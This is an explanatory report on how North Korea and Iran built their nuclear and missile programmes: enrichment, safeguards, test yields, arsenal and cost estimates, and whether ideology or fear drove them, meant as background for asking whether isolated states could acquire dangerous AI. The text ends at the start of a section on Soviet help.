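# How North Korea and Iran acquired nuclear and missile technology, and whether similar states could acquire dangerous AI

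## The two weapons programmes and the technology behind them

North Korea and Iran have each spent decades acquiring the technology for nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, much of that time under international sanctions. North Korea has exploded six nuclear devices and had probably assembled around 60 warheads by January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Iran has no known nuclear weapon, has never tested one and denies wanting one. But it had built a large missile force and the plants to make the material for a bomb before Israel and the United States began bombing both in June 2025.

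Stronger states tried to stop the North Korean and Iranian weapons programmes, and largely failed with North Korea. That history is relevant to whether isolated governments could also acquire dangerous artificial intelligence (AI). To judge the comparison, readers need to know what the two states had to obtain and why it was hard to get.

### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction in which a neutron splits an atom's nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. Only a few materials, called fissile materials, sustain this reaction fast enough to explode. They are highly enriched uranium and plutonium, and making them is the largest and most expensive part of a weapons programme.

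Natural uranium is only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains a nuclear chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. To enrich uranium, or raise its share of uranium-235, engineers turn it into a gas and feed it into centrifuges, fast-spinning machines in which the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. Each centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so a plant runs thousands of them, linked in cascades in which each machine passes slightly richer gas to the next. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent and weapons use about 90 percent, but the same machines can produce either. By convention, high enrichment starts at 20 percent.

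Plutonium is made in reactors, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Workers then dissolve the spent fuel and separate the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. In an appendix to Kristensen and Korda, Friederike Frieß and three co-authors put the plutonium content of spent fuel from gas-cooled reactors, the type North Korea uses, at only about 0.4 percent.

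Outsiders know much more about North Korea's plutonium than about its uranium, because satellites can see the heat and steam from a running reactor, while a centrifuge hall can look like a warehouse.

A state that has fissile material still has to build a weapon from it. The simplest design fires one piece of highly enriched uranium down a barrel into another. It is heavy, wastes uranium and does not work with plutonium, whose stray neutrons start the reaction too early. An implosion design instead uses conventional explosives to squeeze a core evenly. The explosives must fire almost simultaneously, and a burst of neutrons must arrive at the right moment. Metalworkers must also turn uranium gas or plutonium compounds into precisely shaped metal. A missile warhead must also be small and light, and survive launch, flight and the heat of re-entering the atmosphere. A thermonuclear weapon, or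 hydrogen bomb, adds a second stage that the first explosion ignites, which gives a far larger yield. Engineers can practise much of this without fissile material, and most of the suspicion about Iran concerns such work.

### Missiles by range

A ballistic missile fires its engines for the first few minutes, then coasts and falls along an arc, like a thrown stone. Analysts sort these missiles by range. The North Korean examples below come from Kristensen and Korda.

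| Class | Range | North Korean example | Target within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range | under 1,000 km | Hwasong-6 (a Scud) | South Korea |
| Medium-range | 1,000 to 3,000 km | Hwasong-7 (Nodong) | Japan |
| Intermediate-range | 3,000 to 5,500 km | Hwasong-12 | Guam |
| Intercontinental (ICBM) | over 5,500 km | Hwasong-15 and -18 | US mainland |

Longer-range missiles usually have more stages, each of which drops away when its fuel is spent, and they re-enter the atmosphere faster and hotter. Crews normally have to fill a liquid-fuelled missile before launch, which gives an enemy time to find it, whereas a solid-fuelled one can stand ready for years. Iran's force consists mainly of short- and medium-range missiles, enough to hit Israel and the Gulf states, and for years its leaders declared a range limit of 2,000 kilometres.

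### The treaty and its inspectors

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, five states may keep their nuclear weapons but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. These are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, which are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check nuclear material. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

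Under safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, install seals and cameras, and compare the state's records with what they find. They define a "significant quantity" as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, which is roughly the amount at which they can no longer rule out a bomb. The method works well at declared sites but much less well elsewhere.

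The treaty also protects peaceful nuclear technology and sets no limit on enrichment. A government can build centrifuges openly, under inspection, and get close to a weapon without making one. A state that could build a bomb fairly quickly but has not done so is called a threshold state.

### North Korea: from Yongbyon to a tested arsenal

- **1965:** A small Soviet-supplied research reactor starts up at Yongbyon, some 90 kilometres north of the capital, Pyongyang.
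- **1985–86:** North Korea joins the NPT in December 1985. A few months later it starts a larger reactor at Yongbyon, the source of all its known plutonium.
- **1992–94:** The safeguards agreement comes into force only in April 1992, as the IAEA records. Inspectors soon find that their plutonium samples do not fit North Korea's account of its past work. In March 1993 it announces that it will leave the treaty, then suspends the decision one day before it takes effect. A 1994 deal with the United States freezes the reactor.
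- **2002–03:** Washington accuses North Korea of enriching uranium in secret, and the deal collapses. North Korea expels the inspectors and on 10 January 2003 declares its withdrawal, arguing that it has only one day of its old notice left to serve.
- **2006:** First nuclear test.
- **2009–10:** After a partial return, inspectors have to leave again in 2009. The next year North Korea shows visiting American scientists a finished centrifuge hall at Yongbyon.
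- **2017:** Sixth test and first ICBM flights.
- **2018:** North Korea announces a halt to nuclear testing. It goes on testing missiles.

North Korea carried out all six of its nuclear tests in tunnels under a mountain at Punggye-ri, in the north-east of the country. A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

| Test | US-measured magnitude | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
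|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.3 | under 1 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.7 | about 2 to 5 |
| 12 February 2013 | 5.1 | about 6 to 16 |
| 6 January 2016 | 5.1 | about 7 to 16 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.3 | about 15 to 25 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.3 | 100 to 370 |

The last range is from NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*, a country profile by a US non-profit. It is wide because seismologists estimate the yield from how much the ground shook. In the usual formula, magnitude equals a constant plus about 0.75 times the logarithm of the yield, and the constant depends on the rock and the depth of the device. A small error in the magnitude or the constant therefore produces a much larger error in the yield. The United States measured the 2017 test at 6.3 and the test-ban treaty organisation in Vienna measured it at 6.1, and that difference alone changes the estimated yield by a factor of almost two. Either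 way, the explosion was far larger than the earlier ones. North Korea called it a hydrogen bomb, and NCNK's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a briefing by the National Committee on North Korea, treats that as possible.

On 4 July 2017 North Korea fired its first ICBM, the Hwasong-14, almost straight up, and it came down in the sea off Japan. On a flatter path it would have flown more than 5,500 kilometres, the minimum range for an ICBM. The larger Hwasong-15 followed in November, with enough range to reach the whole US mainland, at least with a light payload. These steep flights demonstrate engine power, but they are a poor test of whether a warhead would survive re-entry on the flatter path used in an attack. In 2023 North Korea added a solid-fuelled ICBM, the Hwasong-18.

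### Iran: from the Shah's reactors to 60 percent

- **1957–74:** Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, an American ally, signs a nuclear cooperation agreement with Washington in 1957, and a US-supplied research reactor starts up in Tehran ten years later. Iran ratifies the NPT in 1970. Its safeguards agreement took effect on 15 May 1974, according to the IAEA (2026). That year the Shah also announces plans for some twenty power reactors.
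- **1979:** The Islamic Revolution topples him, and the new leaders drop most of the programme.
- **Mid-1980s:** They take it up again during the war with Iraq. Work on centrifuges begins around 1985, with designs and parts that Iran soon buys from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.
- **August 2002:** An exiled opposition group reveals a large enrichment plant under construction at Natanz.
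- **Late 2003:** Iran stops its organised work on weapon design.
- **2006–10:** Iran begins enriching at Natanz, admits in 2009 to a second plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and in 2010 reaches 20 percent.
- **2015–18:** A deal with six powers caps enrichment at 3.67 percent. President Donald Trump takes the United States out of it in 2018.
- **April 2021:** Iran begins enriching to 60 percent.

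Under the rules it then accepted, Iran had to give design details of a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so it could argue that the unfinished plant at Natanz broke no obligation. The IAEA's investigation later found undeclared material and experiments that did break Iran's obligations.

The evidence that Iran had a nuclear weapons project is stronger than Iran admits, but most of it is old. US intelligence agencies judged in 2007, with high confidence, that Iran had run such a project and halted it in the autumn of 2003. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and continued some scattered activity afterwards, with no credible signs of any after 2009. It said the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. Iran rejects this account. *Issues of Iran's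 Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), also places the order to halt in 2003, the year of a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. It reports that before the strikes US intelligence thought Iran had not restarted the project and was content with threshold status as a deterrent.

By mid-2025 Iran held over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. No civilian power reactor in Iran needs uranium at that level, and a state that has reached it has already done most of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 percent. The stock is a serious capability, but it is still gas in cylinders, several steps short of a warhead, and nobody has shown that Iran decided to take those steps.

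Enrichment capacity does not explain why North Korea has a bomb and Iran does not. Frieß and her co-authors estimate that Iran's two plants had a capacity of 59,000 to 78,000 separative work units (SWU, the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year in February 2025. Their estimate for the one North Korean plant they list, at Yongbyon, is 8,000 to 16,000. North Korea certainly had more capacity elsewhere, but Iran was probably still the larger enricher for years. Iran stopped short of building a bomb, which North Korea had done by 2006 using plutonium.

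### North Korea's arsenal now

Kristensen and Korda, in *North Korean nuclear forces*, estimated that North Korea had around 30 warheads in January 2023, half the 60 they estimated three years later. They now think it has enough fissile material for at least 90. Trump spoke of 57 warheads in August 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, August 26, 2026* (2026).

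They estimate that nearly all of these are single-stage fission weapons of lower yield and only a few are thermonuclear. They also see no public evidence of an operational nuclear warhead for an ICBM. NCNK, however, credits North Korea with warheads compact enough for missiles. Both views can be right, because a warhead on a medium-range missile aimed at Japan faces a much gentler re-entry than one on an ICBM aimed at Chicago.

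Analysts infer these numbers from estimates of how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium North Korea has made, along with its test history and the missiles it fields. The estimates of material are themselves uncertain. Frieß and her co-authors put the stock of highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025 at between 330 and 1,860 kilograms, enough for 13 to 74 bombs at 25 kilograms each. They estimate the plutonium stock at about 40 kilograms, while NTI puts it at 66 to 81. Even the top of the uranium range plus 40 kilograms of plutonium would make fewer than 80 weapons by the IAEA's rule of thumb. The estimate of at least 90 weapons presumably assumes designs that use less material, newer production or both.

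North Korea's production of enriched uranium is growing. In June 2026 its leader, Kim Jong Un, opened a new enrichment plant, probably at Yongbyon, and claimed that capacity for weapons-grade material had more than doubled between 2021 and 2025. Van Diepen (2026), in *North Korea's Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles*, cites expert estimates that the new building holds about 4,600 centrifuges. If none of the capacity went to reactor fuel, they could make 100 to 200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for four to eight weapons. An IAEA report that summer found signs that an annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, had also begun operating in January, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says*. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) identifies Kusong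 as a third suspected location. In 2025 South Korea's unification minister said that four plants were operating, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026).

On 18 November 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that builders had begun extending the original Yongbyon enrichment plant in mid-September. The extension was "externally complete" by late October, but Grossi did not say that centrifuges were running inside it. About a week after his report, Kim toured nuclear production sites and called for more weapons, days after ignoring an offer from Trump to meet, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026). By 3 December satellite images showed work on a large new building beside the main Yongbyon reactor. Zwirko (2026), in *North Korea starts large new construction project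 at Yongbyon nuclear complex*, connects this work to Kim's call.

The IAEA relies almost entirely on satellite imagery, state media photographs and other open sources because its inspectors have not been in North Korea since 2009. Some inferences from these sources are fairly good. For example, steam from the plant that heats the reprocessing building, together with chemical deliveries, pointed to a campaign to separate plutonium from late January to September 2025 (Institute for Science and International Security, *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site*, 2025). Enrichment is harder to assess because analysts can measure a roof and count the machines in a photograph that Pyongyang chose to release, but they cannot see how efficient the centrifuges are, how often they break down or what level of enrichment they produce. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi expected the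 newest Yongbyon plant to increase enrichment capacity significantly, but he conceded in April that the increase was "not easy to calculate" without a visit (Euronews, 2026).

### Terms for AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on learned numbers called model weights, often hundreds of billions of them or more. During training, the model makes predictions about enormous quantities of text and other data, and software repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its errors. The processing power used to train or run a model is called compute. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. Answering one question with a finished model takes a tiny fraction of that compute, though running thousands of copies at once also takes a great many chips. The weights are computer files, and whoever holds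 them can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download them. In distillation, a developer trains another model on a stronger model's outputs, which passes on some of the stronger model's abilities without requiring access to its weights.

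## What isolation and ideology mean, and the priority they gave to weapons

The descriptions "isolated", "ideological" and "putting weapons first" all fit North Korea better than Iran, although people who compare the two countries usually apply them to both. Each description needs a definition before anyone can test it.

### How isolated they are

Isolation can mean a shortage of trade, finance, travel, scientific contact or diplomatic support, and a state can be short of one while having plenty of another. The ratings below are rough judgements, and the Iranian figures predate the 2026 war.

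| | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | Heavy isolation: about $3.1 billion in 2025, nearly all with China | Moderate: about $130 billion in the year to March 2025, not counting crude oil |
| Finance | Near-total: SWIFT, the main network for payment messages between banks, dropped the last North Korean banks in 2017 | Heavy: SWIFT dropped most large Iranian banks in 2018 |
| Travel | Near-total: citizens need state permission to leave, and the few tourists are mostly Russian | Light: several million foreign visits a year and a large diaspora |
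| Science | Near-total: at most a few hundred papers a year in international journals | Light: more than 60,000 papers a year, among the top twenty countries |
| Diplomatic support | Moderate: defence treaties with China and Russia | Moderate: membership of the BRICS group of emerging economies, but no ally with a duty to defend it |

The North Korean trade figure comes from KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, which put China's share at 98.2 percent, according to *朝鲜去年对华贸易占比高达98.2%* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The trade figure equals about $120 per person, compared with more than $1,400 in Iran even without crude oil. North Korea's largest declared export was processed down and feathers, worth $206 million. It imported about $2.2 billion more than it exported, so it must have paid for much of the difference with income not included in the trade figures.

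Some of that income comes from Russia, which has bought North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, and some from workers abroad and from hacking. China's real share of North Korea's foreign business is therefore lower than 98 percent, though nobody knows by how much. AsiaOne's *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026) reports that Chinese customs recorded $2.53 billion of trade with North Korea in the first ten months of 2026, on course to pass the total for 2019, the last year before the pandemic. In October the two countries opened a road bridge over the Yalu River that had stood idle for 12 years, and by late November satellite images showed lines of lorries waiting to cross it.

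Iran is much less cut off than North Korea. Before the 2026 war it exported roughly 1.5 million barrels of oil a day, about nine-tenths of it to China, and its researchers regularly published with colleagues in Europe and North America. But it lacks protection. When Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025, no other government sent forces to help. North Korea trades far less but has two nuclear-armed neighbours bound by treaty to defend it. Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang in June 2026 for the first time in seven years.

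### What counts as ideological rule

Under ideological rule, leaders claim their authority from a doctrine, treat it as beyond question and use the state to enforce it. Many governments have done this to some degree. Althaus and co-authors, in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, use a narrower idea. They worry about what fanatics could do with advanced AI, and they define fanaticism by three marks:

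- absolute certainty about facts and morals, usually resting on an infallible text, leader or party
- a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them"
- a readiness to use any means, including extreme violence.

They treat each mark of fanaticism as a matter of degree and think the most dangerous fanatics show all of them strongly. Someone who hates an enemy but can still change his mind is less dangerous, and so is someone who is certain but unwilling to kill.

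By this standard, Althaus and his co-authors judge that only three authoritarian states are clearly under fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan under the Taliban. They add that they are not experts on these countries and that reasonable observers will disagree. The three states have about 2 percent of the world's people and 0.5 percent of its GDP. Iran produces nearly all of that output, and North Korea's national income is only about 0.03 percent of the world total.

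Their evidence is mostly about how the two regimes treat their own people and talk about their enemies. For North Korea they cite indoctrination from early childhood and a network of prison camps. For Iran they cite the morality police, the official chant of "Death to America" and a 2023 speech in which the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, called the slogan a policy. This is good evidence of dogma and hatred, but weaker evidence of the third mark, at least abroad, because it does not show how either regime decides when to fight, bargain or back down.

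The record on that question is mixed. In 1988 Iran's revolutionary leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, accepted a ceasefire with Iraq that he compared to drinking poison. In 2015 Khamenei accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. North Korea froze its plutonium reactor for eight years in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors. Both regimes have also killed opponents abroad, but they have usually avoided acts that would lead to their own destruction.

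Isfahani (2026), in *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits*, disagrees. He describes a regime that sees the world as a fight between the "downtrodden" and the "empire". He quotes a 1980 sermon in which Khamenei called both martyrdom and worldly success victories, and he infers that leaders who believe this fear destruction much less than other enemies do. If he is right, deterrence will not work well on Iran. But Khamenei gave that sermon just after Iraq had invaded, when any leader would have been telling soldiers that their deaths had meaning, and he later spent decades avoiding a full war with the United States. Isfahani is also research director of an Iranian opposition group, and his article calls for the regime's destruction.

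Althaus and his co-authors observe that fanatical regimes often allow islands of practical, non-ideological thinking in fields that bring power, such as weapons, and this fits the record fairly well. A centrifuge engineer in such a state can measure, fail and correct mistakes like an engineer anywhere else. So even when a regime is rightly called fanatical, we may not be able to infer much from that about how competently or recklessly it will run a weapons programme.

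### Juche and the policy of building weapons and the economy together

North Korea's official ideology is Juche, usually translated as self-reliance. Kim Il Sung, the country's founder, began promoting it in 1955, partly to keep Soviet and Chinese influence out of his party. A set of principles from 1974 requires unconditional obedience to the leader. Self-reliance is an obvious reason to have nuclear weapons, since a state with its own deterrent does not have to trust an ally to defend it. But self-reliance is a poor description of the country's economy, as the trade figures show.

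In March 2013, a little over a year after taking power, Kim Jong Un adopted a policy called *byungjin*, or parallel development, to build nuclear weapons and the economy at the same time. State media argued that a nuclear deterrent was cheap compared with a large conventional army and would leave more for civilians. In April 2018 Kim declared the policy a success and said the party would now concentrate on the economy, but the shift did not last. North Korea passed a law in September 2022 declaring its nuclear status irreversible, and in September 2025 Kim announced another parallel policy, for nuclear and conventional forces, as Jones reports in *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China*. In March 2026 Kim told the legislature that the country had been right in "giving priority to getting a security guarantee of our own", a justification that an ordinary nationalist government could also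 have given.

### Clerical rule and the ruling against nuclear weapons

The Islamic Republic is based on Khomeini's doctrine that a senior Islamic jurist should have the final say over the state. This jurist, the supreme leader, commands the armed forces and holds office for life. Iranians elect a president and parliament, but a council of clerics and lawyers vets the candidates and can block laws.

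Ali Khamenei, supreme leader from 1989, issued a fatwa, or religious legal opinion, against nuclear weapons, and Iranian diplomats cited it for two decades as proof of peaceful intent. PressTV's *Imam Khamenei's historic fatwa against nuclear weapons through lens of civilization-building jurisprudence* (2026), an account from Iranian state media, derives the fatwa from Quranic principles of justice and humanity. Its exact scope was never clear, because some of Khamenei's statements covered making and storing the weapons and others covered only their use. Isfahani argues that the fatwa only ever banned their use. Under either reading, Iran could still enrich uranium to 60 percent, because enriched uranium is not itself a weapon.

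It is hard to tell whether the ruling restrained anyone. The order to halt work on weapon design came in the same year, 2003, but so did the first international inspections at Natanz and the American invasion of Iraq. Those events might have led even a leader with no religious objection to halt the work.

A strike in February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war on Iran, killed Ali Khamenei, who had issued the ruling. His son Mojtaba succeeded him in March. According to Isfahani, by November nobody had verified any photograph, recording or video of the new leader made since the strike. Israeli officials believe he survived it with severe wounds. Perry (2026), in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, also quotes former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures who think the Revolutionary Guards, the ideological armed force that runs Iran's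 missiles, may now dominate the main decisions. If so, calling Iran a state under clerical rule is somewhat misleading.

Since the autumn, several Iranian officials have attacked the ruling or declared it over. On 30 October a senior Friday prayer leader, whose sermons follow official guidance, called a change of nuclear doctrine "a national demand". In November a senior general said that religious rulings on nuclear weapons could change (Goldberg 2026, *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?*). In an American interview broadcast on 7 December, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that after Khamenei's killing Iran no longer had a fatwa against the bomb. He also said that an agreement with Washington could still ensure that Iran never built one, according to Akila News (2026), an Indian news site.

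This could be a bargaining position or preparation for a bomb. Isfahani thinks it is preparation, partly because Iran has already broken its declared missile limit of 2,000 kilometres. He reports that it fired two missiles in March towards the base on Diego Garcia, some 4,000 kilometres away, though Tehran denied it. Araghchi's offer of a deal suggests a bargaining position. In either case, Iran's leaders have now lost one of their public reasons for not building a weapon.

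### Fear as the rival explanation

A simpler explanation is that both states wanted these weapons because they feared attack. Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, set out three models of why governments seek the bomb in his 1996 essay *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* In the security model, a government wants a deterrent against a stronger or nuclear-armed enemy and cannot rely on an ally to provide one. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers and politicians push for the bomb because it brings them budgets, power or votes, and they play up foreign threats to get it. In the norms model, leaders want the bomb because they think a modern, independent state should have one, or give it up because they come to see it as shameful. Ideology fits mostly in the norms model, though a ruling party can also use the bomb to strengthen its position at home.

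North Korea had good reason to be afraid. American bombers destroyed most of its cities in the Korean War, and the United States kept nuclear weapons in the South from 1958 to 1991. According to NTI's *North Korea Nuclear Overview*, Kim Il Sung reportedly asked China to share its nuclear weapons technology after the first Chinese test in October 1964, and Mao Zedong refused. The Soviet Union recognised South Korea in 1990 and China did in 1992, as the North's economy was collapsing. Within a few years, the North lost much of the protection and aid it had depended on.

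Iran's fears have different sources. Iraq invaded in 1980 and attacked Iranian troops with chemical weapons, while most outside powers helped Iraq or ignored the attacks. Iran's new leaders resumed nuclear work during that war. Iran also faces Israel, which has nuclear weapons, and from 2003 American armies were in neighboring Iraq and Afghanistan.

Officials in both countries drew lessons from the fall of Saddam Hussein in Iraq and Muammar Gaddafi in Libya. Saddam had no nuclear weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, and he was overthrown and later executed. Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme that December in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 rebels overthrew and killed him with the help of NATO air strikes. During the bombing, North Korea's foreign ministry said the Libyan deal had been a trick to disarm the country before attacking it. Khamenei made a similar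 point that spring, mocking Gaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and shipping it to the West.

These lessons came too late to explain why either programme began, since both were under way by the 1980s. They better explain why the two governments later refused to disarm. Iran's experience now adds to them, since it stopped short of building a bomb and came under attack anyway.

### What could separate fear from ideology

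Some threatened states without such ideologies have also sought the bomb. Israel and Pakistan built it. South Korea and Taiwan, which doubted that the United States would protect them, ran secret programmes in the 1970s until the United States made them stop. The Taliban are fanatical but have no known nuclear programme. These cases favour fear over ideology as the main motive, but fear is not a full explanation, because most threatened states never build a bomb.

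The timing of a government's decisions reveals little about whether fear drove its weapons program. A frightened government should work harder when the danger grows and ease off when it passes, but it can be hard to tell which has happened. Iran halted its weapon design work a few months after American forces removed its worst enemy, Saddam Hussein, and put a large army next door. Fear could explain the halt either because the Iraqi threat had gone or because the American threat had made getting caught too dangerous. Fear could have explained a decision to continue equally well, so the halt is almost no evidence that fear drove the program.

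A long and credible security guarantee would better test whether fear drives a regime to seek weapons. If the regime kept its weapons after years of real safety, its claim to need them out of fear would look like an excuse. Nobody has offered a guarantee that both sides believed and kept. Under the 1994 deal, North Korea stopped making plutonium but secretly began to acquire centrifuges, which could reflect either bad faith or a sensible hedge against a partner it did not trust.

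Private records might settle the question of motive. In 2003, American forces captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings, and historians have used them to study why he wanted a bomb. No comparable record of the Kims or Khamenei is public. The nuclear archive that Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018 contains designs and plans, but the material Israel has released covers the work more than the motive.

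On the present evidence, fear explains fairly well why both states wanted the option of building a bomb. Ideology probably matters more in explaining how long they kept going and how much they gave up to do so. Even there, the governments' control may have mattered more than their beliefs, because neither country had voters or a free press able to end the programme.

### Decades of work

A programme has sustained priority if a government keeps it funded, staffed and protected for decades, through changes of leader and through crises when the money is urgently needed elsewhere.

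North Korea meets this definition. According to the Nautilus Institute, its effort began with the small research reactor of 1965, where it trained its first specialists, and moved in the 1970s to a domestic fuel cycle, meaning the ability to produce and process its own reactor fuel. North Korea started building its plutonium-producing reactor in 1979 and carried out its first nuclear test 27 years later. The programme has continued under three generations of the Kim family. NTI reports that Kim Il Sung left the daily running of nuclear sites to the cabinet and the Academy of Sciences but made every decision on weapons himself.

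Iran's case is less straightforward, because it gave sustained priority to enrichment and missiles but not, as far as anyone has shown, to a finished bomb. It worked on centrifuges for about forty years before the bombing of June 2025, under two supreme leaders and presidents from rival factions. Its missile programme is equally old, but Iran stopped organised work on weapon design in 2003.

North Korea's spending during the famine of the late 1990s shows the priority it gave to weapons. The famine killed somewhere between several hundred thousand and more than two million people. The reactor at Yongbyon was frozen in those years, so the government was not making plutonium during the famine, contrary to a common belief. But it spent money that could have bought grain on other weapons technology. In August 1998 North Korean engineers launched a three-stage rocket over Japan, and around the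 same time the government began acquiring centrifuge technology.

Iran lost income rather than food. Its oil exports fell by more than half between 2011 and 2013 as the United States and Europe tightened sanctions. Meanwhile, it roughly doubled the number of centrifuges installed at Natanz and Fordow, from about 10,000 in early 2012 to 19,000 in late 2013. When the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, exports fell further, to a few hundred thousand barrels a day at their lowest. Iran responded by expanding enrichment again.

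Both states also rewarded the people who did the work. Kim Jong Un built whole districts of new apartments in Pyongyang for scientists and engineers, in a country where housing depends on political favour. Iran lets some of its best graduates do research instead of military service and gives its murdered nuclear scientists war heroes' funerals. Much of this evidence comes from state media, which have a strong incentive to publicise such rewards, and neither government publishes what these workers earn. North Korea's workforce does not seem to have been very large. According to Lee (2012), a South Korean defence source recalled that a North Korean vice-minister had once asked for compensation for laying off 3,000 nuclear engineers.

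### What the weapons cost

*Premeditated* (2026), a report by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, gives the most widely quoted estimate of North Korea's nuclear spending, $656 million for 2025. That is the lowest of the nine nuclear-armed states and less than a hundredth of the American figure. South Korea's central bank put the North's national income that year at 48.5 trillion South Korean won ($33.79 billion), The Korea Times (2026) reports. By these estimates, nuclear spending was 1.9 percent of national income, which is close to GDP in a country with so little foreign investment.

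That looks like a measurement, but it is mostly an assumption. ICAN had no North Korean budget to work from, so it multiplied three numbers:

- **National income:** 44.4 trillion South Korean won, the central bank's estimate for 2024.
- **Military share:** 35 percent, from a South Korean think tank's estimate in 2009.
- **Nuclear share of military spending:** 6 percent, from a 2011 estimate by Global Zero, a disarmament group.

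The result is 932 billion won, which ICAN converts to $656 million. ICAN misprints the military total as 1.55 trillion won instead of 15.5 trillion (35 percent of 44.4 trillion), but this does not affect the final figure. The share of national income is 2.1 percent whatever the income figure, because 0.35 times 0.06 is 0.021. The share given above was 1.9 percent only because the two figures use different years and exchange rates.

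ICAN reports that North Korea's nuclear spending rose by 4 percent from the previous year, but the rise comes entirely from changes in the income estimate and the exchange rate. This method would have given the same figure even if Kim had doubled his nuclear budget in 2025.

The fixed shares are doubtful. VOA, the American state broadcaster, reported in 2017 that the usual estimate of military spending was about a quarter of GDP. Global Zero's full estimate for nuclear weapons in 2011 was $700 million, according to NDTV. That is 8 percent of the think tank's $8.7 billion estimate for the whole military in 2009. Applying these alternative shares to the 2025 income figure gives a wide range of spending estimates.

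| Military share of income | Nuclear share of military spending | Nuclear share of income | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6% | 1.5% | $507 million |
| 25% | 8% | 2.0% | $676 million |
| 35% | 6% | 2.1% | $710 million |
| 35% | 8% | 2.8% | $946 million |

The true uncertainty is wider still, because Global Zero made its estimate before four of the six nuclear tests and before any ICBM had flown, and because the income figure is also weak. Jones points out that North Korea has published no regular national accounts since the 1960s and no budget totals since the early 1980s, so the central bank estimates the North's output and values it at South Korean prices. Those prices are a poor guide to what a North Korean engineer or tunnel costs. The Japan Times (2016) reported that experts saw virtually free labour as one reason the programme was so cheap.

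Estimates of the total cost differ even more. The South Korean government put it at $1.1 billion to $3.2 billion by early 2016, while the anonymous expert Lee quotes had already put it at $6.58 billion or more in 2012. These are all small sums for a state, even a poor one. Missile estimates are also low. VOA reported that South Korea's defence ministry valued the first 31 ballistic missiles Kim Jong Un test-fired at $97 million in total.

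The burden of North Korea's military as a whole is much heavier. If it takes 25 to 35 percent of national income, the country is spending at a rate that others reach only in a major war. SIPRI put Ukraine's military spending in 2025 at 40 percent of GDP and Russia's at 7.5 percent. Its estimate for Iran in 2024 was about 2 percent, though this probably leaves out money from oil that the government gives the armed forces to sell. Iran has never published a full account of its nuclear spending, and no outside estimate of the yearly cost is reliable enough to compare with its GDP.

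For both countries, the largest cost was probably lost trade and investment. In a 2013 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Ali Vaez and Karim Sadjadpour put Iran's losses in oil revenue and foreign investment at well over $100 billion. The Council on Foreign Relations published a projection that the nuclear programme would cost North Korea more than $100 billion in trade by 2020. That projection assumes that without the bomb North Korea would also have reformed its economy and opened it to its neighbours, which the Kims might never have allowed.

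## Help from other governments

Both programmes were cheap partly because other governments had already paid for some of the work. Soviet teachers trained North Korea's first reactor operators, and Iran got its first medium-range missile by buying one that North Korea had developed. Foreign help took three forms:

- **Civilian cooperation:** training, reactors and fuel, usually supplied openly and under safeguards.
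- **Sensitive assistance:** help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design, or a supply of weapons-grade material. The term comes from Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, a statistical study of how such help spreads nuclear weapons.
- **Missile transfers:** complete missiles, parts, or the equipment to make them.

Kroenig leaves reactors out of sensitive assistance, even those that suit plutonium production, and concedes that the line is often fuzzy in practice.

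### What Moscow gave North Korea and what it refused

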